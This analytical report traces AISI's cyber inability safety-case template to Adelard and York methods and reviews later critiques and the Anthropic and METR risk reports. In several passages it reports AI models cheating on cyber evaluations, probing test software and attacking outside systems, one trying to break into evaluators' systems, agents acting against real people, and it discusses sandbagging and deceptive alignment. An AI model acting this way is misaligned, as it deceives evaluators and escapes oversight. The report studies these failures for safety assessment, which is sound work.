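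Two of the same researchers had recently helped to write *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which illustrated a safety objective with a limit of one in ten million per year on the chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Getting from a score on hacking challenges to any statement about deaths per year is harder than setting such a limit, and the template provides no method for doing so.

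The template also covers only cyber risk and does not try to show that the whole system is safe. It leaves out the side-claim that the developer has listed all the major types of risk and that their combined risk is acceptable. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a summary for general readers, explains that a full case would also need arguments about the organisation, such as its safety culture and staff training, which the template omits.

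### What came from Adelard

CAE, the notation used in the template, came from the British nuclear industry. In *Safety and Assurance Cases* (2010), Bloomfield and Bishop trace it to their involvement in the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. They and their colleagues first documented the ideas in SHIP, a European research project, and Adelard published them in a safety case manual in 1998.

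The manual's basic scheme of claims, arguments and evidence left engineers free to argue in almost any way. In *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014) studied the structure of real cases and derived five standard argument steps, which they called building blocks. The five are decomposition, substitution, concretion (which makes a vague claim precise), calculation or proof, and evidence incorporation (which connects a claim directly to the evidence for it). A block is a much smaller unit of reuse than a York pattern such as ALARP, which specifies the claims to make about a hazard. A block specifies only how a claim relates to the ones below it.

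Adelard then applied the blocks to machine learning. In *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) used them to outline a case for an experimental self-driving vehicle, but were unsure whether the existing blocks would be enough. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) then published safety case templates for autonomous systems, written for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a monitor for a machine learning component, a sensor that uses machine learning, and changes to the system over time.

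Bloomfield and colleagues describe two extremes of template. A legal template for a will needs little more than names and details, while a Microsoft Word template handles the routine parts and leaves the thinking to the user. They wanted their templates to support engineers' reasoning without replacing it, so they accompanied each diagram with a long discussion of the issues and possible evidence. They also listed defeaters for each template and held workshops with outside experts to find more.

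The AISI template derives directly from this work. Goemans and colleagues cite the 2014 paper for decomposition and substitution. They cite the 2021 report when introducing the idea of a safety case template and when defining a defeater, and they say it influenced their structure. They also thank Bloomfield for comments. They mainly borrowed methods from the earlier work. Their argument contains nothing that corresponds to Adelard's sensor or safety monitor, and they warn that older safety case literature does not necessarily transfer well to frontier AI.

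Goemans and colleagues also loosened the substitution block. Adelard's definition moves from a claim about one object to a claim about an *equivalent* object, but they write "similar" instead. If a set of hacking challenges were equivalent to attacking a power station, a model's failure on the challenges would show that it couldn't carry out the attack. When the challenges are only similar, the side-claim has to justify that inference. In 2020, Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby had already proposed a stricter form of CAE called Assurance 2.0. According to a summary by SRI, Rushby's research institute, the sub-claims and side-claim together should logically guarantee the claim above them. A developer who wanted to meet that standard would need a very strong side-claim about the proxy tasks.

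### What came from York

Goemans and colleagues describe GSN but use CAE, because CAE diagrams are simpler for readers who are new to both notations. GSN was the more obvious choice, since *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes it as the most commonly used notation for safety arguments, and Bloomfield and Bishop called it dominant in UK defence.

Unlike GSN, basic CAE has no symbol for context. Goemans and colleagues define their attackers, targets and types of attack in an appendix table, so a reader who looks only at the diagram won't learn, for example, that an "apprentice" attacker has up to three years' experience. Bloomfield and Bishop defend this general approach, arguing that context is often too rich for a diagram and belongs in the text.

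The template's 79 references include the 2021 GSN standard and three works by Kelly: a paper on reviewing arguments, a handbook chapter on safety cases and an introduction to GSN written with Weaver. Goemans and colleagues use these to define a safety case and describe the notations. The template doesn't cite Kelly and McDermid's paper on patterns, Kelly's proposal for modules or the avionics group's reports. The GSN standard covers patterns and contracts between modules, but the template cites it only for the basic symbols. Adelard's 2021 report cites nothing by Kelly.

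York's ideas could still have reached the template through Adelard, because Bloomfield and Bishop mentioned both patterns and contracts in their 2010 history, but the citations don't show that this happened. Some features of the template only resemble York's work. Goemans and colleagues number their risk models from 1 to *n*, much as a York pattern repeats a goal for each function. They also envisage a separate safety case for each type of risk, which resembles a set of modules, but they define no interfaces or contracts for joining the cases.

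York and Adelard both drew on Toulmin's model of argument, but Adelard's accounts differ on how much its method relied on his work. In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra say they based their method on his work and their experience of real safety cases. In 2010, Bloomfield and Bishop wrote that they had developed the method "somewhat independently". The earlier paper shows how both notations fit Toulmin's scheme, with a GSN goal and a CAE claim in the same position. This shared structure is enough to explain why the diagrams look alike, even if neither group copied the other.

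York is also connected to the 2021 templates through funding. City, University of London's *Reducing risk in computer-based systems by using a "claims, arguments evidence" framework* credits them partly to research funded by the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a partnership between York and the Lloyd's Register Foundation. The templates name only the defence laboratory as sponsor, though Adelard's 2019 article acknowledges the programme. The funding supported Adelard's research, but it isn't evidence that Adelard borrowed York's patterns.

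York's own work on AI includes the AMLAS guidance (2021), which attaches GSN patterns to each stage of developing a machine learning component. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli, Hawkins and their colleagues proposed a safety case structure for the whole system around such a component and extended it to frontier AI.

### Templates, sketches and patterns

The plans for safety cases that AISI set out earlier in 2024 concentrated on sketches rather than templates. The sketches would deal mainly with loss of control, in models more advanced than any that then existed. AISI uses "sketch" to mean a detailed but speculative safety case for one safety method, with guesses for unknown details. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues later described sketches as "best guesses" about the argument for a particular system, and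 templates as rough arguments for a developer to fill in.

AISI accepted that guessing details would make sketches less widely applicable than templates. It wanted the details because people can find flaws more easily in a specific argument than in a general one. For example, a developer might hire a red team, people who try to break its safety measures, and offer the team's failure as evidence that the measures work. A reviewer can't judge that evidence without knowing where the model will run, what the measures are and how many attempts the team had. A sketch specifies all three, even if a real developer's details would differ.

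Buhl, Pfau and colleagues published a sketch of this kind in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. An inability argument would not work for this agent, so they argue that the company could train it to be honest through debate, in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers. Their case has four main claims: the agent has become good at debating, good debaters are mostly honest, the agent will stay about as honest after deployment, and its work can tolerate some errors. Several steps depend on research that nobody had completed, and the sketch lists the problems still to be solved.

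To use the cyber template, a developer with a real model would have to supply its own risk models, tasks, pass marks and results, all of which it could produce with existing methods. The debate sketch already describes an imagined agent, training method and workplace, so a developer would first have to replace the guesses with facts and find out whether the underlying research had succeeded.

The York pattern shows its blanks most clearly of the three, because its notation marks each one. In the cyber template, the non-expert who attacks infrastructure is an example, but the diagram puts it in the same kind of box as the permanent parts of the argument, so a developer has to read the text to learn what to replace. One in a hurry might keep the example and test nothing else.

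The template's conditions of use are also harder to find. A York pattern has an entry for where it applies and, ideally, where it doesn't. Adelard's 2021 report comes close by naming its intended readers and systems, which are an unarmed transport vehicle on reasonably well-managed terrain and a surveillance drone. Goemans and colleagues spread their conditions through the paper. For instance, they say a model with openly published weights needs more foresight because the developer can't recall downloaded copies. Perhaps the most important condition is missing from the diagram. AISI advises in a separate summary that confidence in the argument should fall as a model's test results approach the danger thresholds.

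## Do reusable arguments fit frontier AI?

When AISI published the cyber template, it invited developers to apply the template to real systems. Researchers have since tested the template's logic and tried to extend it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written its own safety arguments.

### How others have used the template

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0, the stricter form of CAE, to the cyber template. For a fragment of the argument with seven parts, they found that a developer must be 99.3% sure of each part to have 95% confidence in the whole. If the parts are independent, 0.993 to the power of seven is about 0.95.

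A full safety case would be much larger. If it had 100 such parts, each with a 99.3% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold would be about 50%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach the necessary confidence, especially in claims about the future. They add that their fragment fails if any one part fails, and that several different arguments for the same claim might do better. If two independent arguments each had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be 1%. But arguments about a model's abilities tend to rely on the same tests, so independence is hard to achieve.

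Barrett and colleagues also tried to make the estimates repeatable. They used a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of pooling expert judgement, with language models in place of the experts. Other people can rerun such a process and check its reasoning, but its estimates may be wrong even if they are repeatable.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, consider the cyber template too narrow, because it covers only a few kinds of claim and evidence. They also argue that older patterns suit systems built to a specification, whereas developers discover many of an AI model's abilities after training it. They propose four new patterns, for situations in which:

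- testing keeps revealing new abilities;
- no correct answer exists to test against, so developers compare the system with whatever it replaces;
- the system changes after release;
- someone must decide whether a risk falls below a threshold.

Their patterns for updates build on an earlier proposal for dynamic safety cases, which link claims to live measurements. Their case study is an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. People already do that job, so comparing the system with existing practice makes sense. The study provides little evidence about frontier models, whose worst risks may have no existing practice to compare against.

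It is less clear whether any developer has published a completed cyber template. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) lists research and company documents on AI safety cases, and none of them is a completed template for a named model. The list is illustrative, so it may omit one.

Anthropic has published arguments about real models, but not in the form of the cyber template. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. A LessWrong post, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, said this was the first time a developer had made "something like a safety case" for a model.

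Anthropic also wanted to reuse its argument. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic argued its assessment would apply to future models within a stated scope. In February 2026 the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6, "or a less capable Anthropic model", posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR's reviewers wrote in their *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that they did not think Anthropic had adequately supported that conclusion.

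Reusing a stronger model's safety argument for weaker models is sensible, but it depends on what "weaker" means, because a model with lower overall scores may still be better at the skill that matters. The method also doesn't help with the next, more capable model, which is usually the one people are worried about.

### The cyber template on a 2026 model

Suppose OpenAI wanted to fill in the cyber template for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested in spring 2026. AISI found that the model was one of the strongest it had tested on cyber tasks, and the second to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks.

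The template's example claim, that the model can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, would be very hard to defend. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could do apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and began completing expert-level ones in 2025. AISI defines an apprentice as having less than a year of experience and the template says one to three years, but the expert tasks typically require at least ten. Strictly, the developer would still need to compare people's scores with the model's on the same tasks. It would also have to explain why a non-expert who can hand the work to such a model would still fall short of an apprentice.

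Choosing a harder threshold would not fix the argument. The developer might truthfully claim that GPT-5.5 can't raise an expert to the level of a state-backed team, but that claim doesn't cover any easier attack. Once a model can help with the easiest attacks, the developer can no longer infer that it can't help with harder ones.

AISI warns that confidence falls near a danger threshold because the tests may not reflect real ability, the threshold may be in the wrong place and the model may be sandbagging. But if results are well past the apprentice level, the claim that the model lacks the dangerous capability is probably false. The developer would then need to argue that safeguards prevent misuse, as AISI expected in 2024 for more capable systems.

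For a weaker model, the template's central claim might still hold, but the developer would need better evidence than in 2024. AISI has found that letting a model use more computing power during a test raises its measured ability, so a low score may reflect the tester's budget. The attacker in the template is a non-expert with up to $1,000 to spend, so the test should allow at least as much computing as that would buy. If prices fall, the same attacker can afford more attempts than the old result covers, even though the model hasn't changed.

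Another difficulty is that models try to cheat on evaluations. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating on its cyber evaluations had tried to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes models searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the exercise and probing the test software for answers. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often.

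Automatically checking whether the model found the hidden string is therefore no longer enough to grade these challenges. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. The models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

In an inability argument, an inflated score errs on the side of caution, because it makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Correcting the score may be riskier, because testers who count every run that involved cheating as a failure may throw away evidence of real hacking ability. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure. A score of zero on the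 task would be accurate, but it would leave out the attempted break-in, which was the most important result.

### How much weight limited ability still carries

Anthropic's August 2026 argument about misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend, relies on more than the models' inability to cause harm. The *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight main claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern how likely severe misalignment is, whether Anthropic's safeguards would limit the harm, and whether the company has considered enough threats.

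Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and alignment training, and considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, but it suggests that the claims about safeguards and alignment training were not yet strong enough to replace inability as the main reason to think the risk was low.

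Developers may soon be unable to rely on inability arguments, which hold that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. These arguments weaken when models improve, and also when testers can no longer tell how much they have improved. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also at METR, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models' AI research abilities were becoming harder to measure.

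### Can developers argue each risk separately?

Goemans and colleagues planned separate safety cases for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Combining them requires a side-claim that risks acceptable on their own are also acceptable together. They expect developers to support this claim mainly with assessments by outsiders, including government authorities. In an invented example, a regulator tolerates a 1% chance of catastrophe per year, and a developer shows a 0.4% chance for each of the three risks. Each is below the limit, but the total is about 1.2%. The developer could give each risk a fixed share of the limit, but the template doesn't set a numerical limit.

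Risks can also interact, like the functions in the functional breakdown pattern. A model's hacking ability matters to the cyber case, but it also affects loss of control, because the model could use it to escape a restricted environment. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The cyber template covers only human attackers, and Goemans and colleagues left AI systems that act on their own for later research. A loss-of-control case that left hacking to the cyber team would also miss such an incident.

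The three cases would also share evidence. Each would depend on tests of what the model can do, so a model that hid its abilities could undermine all three.

Anthropic's August report is divided in a similar way. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic treats misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons as separate threat models, and that the list is not exhaustive. METR reviewed the first two in separate documents, which shows that outsiders can examine the parts one at a time, although someone still has to make an argument about the total risk.

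The avionics group's criteria help show where modules might work, but the group wrote them for aircraft software, so applying them to AI is an extrapolation.

| Criterion | The AI model | The software around it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable changes | Poor fit: developers discover many abilities only after training | Better fit: developers choose when and how to change a filter or monitor |
| Separable parts | Poor fit: the same network does the hacking, the chemistry and everything else | Good fit: each safeguard can have its own specification and tests |
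| Non-interference | Poor fit: training that improves one ability may change others | Mixed: one stolen copy of the model would bypass several safeguards at once |

On this analysis, a developer could benefit from putting each safeguard in its own module, but would have to treat the model as one large module and re-examine all of it after further training. In Kelly's terms, a new model is an architectural change, and modules save little work after that kind of change.

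Companies that build products on someone else's model have even less control. Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier may update the model without notice. A safety case contract could name the exact version, the tools the model may use and the computing budget used in the tests. Fenn worried that designers would leave out this sort of context. A contract this specific would lapse whenever the supplier changed the model, and the product's developer might not know that it had lapsed.

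### The York critique

Feakins and colleagues at York think AI researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case without enough of the method. They argue that this matters because the justification for using safety cases in AI rests largely on their record in other industries, and it doesn't carry over unless the methods behind that record do too.

One of their criticisms is that the cyber template gives evidence for its claim that the system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks" but no argument for why that evidence is enough. The criticism is fair, but adding an argument wouldn't fix the claim. The evidence consists of plans for monitoring and emergency response, which might limit the harm from a new kind of attack but can't show that the risk is zero. Goemans and colleagues concede this in their defeater about fast-spreading harm. The evidence would better support a claim that the developer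 would contain such an attack within a stated time.

Feakins and colleagues also object that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not because the aircraft didn't crash when tested. Goemans and colleagues had already said that their template was for deployment decisions and that earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model, also mattered, but the template includes no argument that those earlier decisions were sound.

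The aircraft comparison is limited because engineers understand how a design decision affects an aircraft much better than AI developers understand how a training decision affects a model. AI safety cases therefore have to rely more on test results. But developers can still make arguments about some design choices, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, which Feakins and colleagues mention. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well in openly available protein models, though further training might undo it.

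A third complaint is that safety cases should not become fixed rules, but this applies less to AISI. Feakins and colleagues direct it at a 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and three co-authors, who suggested turning safety arguments into hard standards. Goemans and colleagues, by contrast, offered their template as a proof of concept and stressed their uncertainty about the details.

The last complaint is about dividing the life cycle. *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (2025), by Benjamin Hilton and three AISI colleagues, discusses separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Feakins and colleagues say this would break up an assessment that ought to consider the whole system. But in 2001 Kelly, also at York, had already proposed dividing safety cases into modules with declared interfaces and contracts. A better objection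 would be that a pretraining case needs these too. For example, it would have to state which dangerous material remained in the data, so that the people writing the deployment case could take it into account.

The York critics, Feakins and colleagues, acknowledge that Hilton and colleagues discuss steps during development in their AISI paper, and treat the choice of notation and top-level claim as open problems. The two groups disagree more sharply about organisations. Feakins and colleagues read the paper as implying that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. They argue that a safe organisation matters more when systems are more capable, which seems right if staff mistakes could do more damage.

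### York's alternative

Feakins and colleagues offer their own GSN argument, whose top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below that goal are two example hazards: deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

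This outlines a whole life cycle better than the cyber template does, but covers testing in much less detail. The evidence comes from published research on various models and methods, so the argument doesn't show that any particular system is safe. Feakins and colleagues also don't discuss how their two hazards might interact. A deceptive model could hide its knowledge of weapons during testing, so the evidence for the second branch would depend on the first.

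ALARP also cannot, on its own, deal with a harm treated as infinite. They observe that if a model had even a tiny chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite, and they suggest that ALARP eases this difficulty. But if the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability has infinite value, so no finite cost is grossly disproportionate and the developer could never stop reducing the risk. ALARP can help only after someone has put a finite value on the harm or set an acceptably low probability, which are the decisions AI developers and regulators find hardest.

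### Do safety cases make people reason worse?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025). According to Feakins and colleagues, Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe has a reason to look only for supporting evidence.

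Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers have long known about this failure, which they call "paper safety". They trace the criticism to Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan. They say a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, which is much of what Greenblatt wants. This explains how a good safety case should work, but Greenblatt worries about what companies will produce under commercial pressure. The Nimrod example suggests that even an industry with long experience of safety cases can get them wrong.

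Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses, look for evidence in many ways and publish as much of it as possible. An investigator who only checks a company's list of claims may miss a danger the company left out.

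Barrett and colleagues propose to address bias by bringing in outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws in the safety case. That could work alongside Cotra's approach, since an investigator's findings can become defeaters. It would not help much if the company withheld the evidence the outsiders needed.

A written structure makes an argument easier to challenge. AISI said that feedback on the cyber template had exposed many specific disagreements and had begun to resolve some of them. The York critics could object to one numbered claim about novel attacks without rejecting the rest of the argument. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, but thought that trying could improve a safety case by revealing where the doubts lay. METR's reviewers could accept the conclusion of Anthropic's misalignment argument while giving different reasons for it, a difference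 readers could not notice if a company published only its conclusion.
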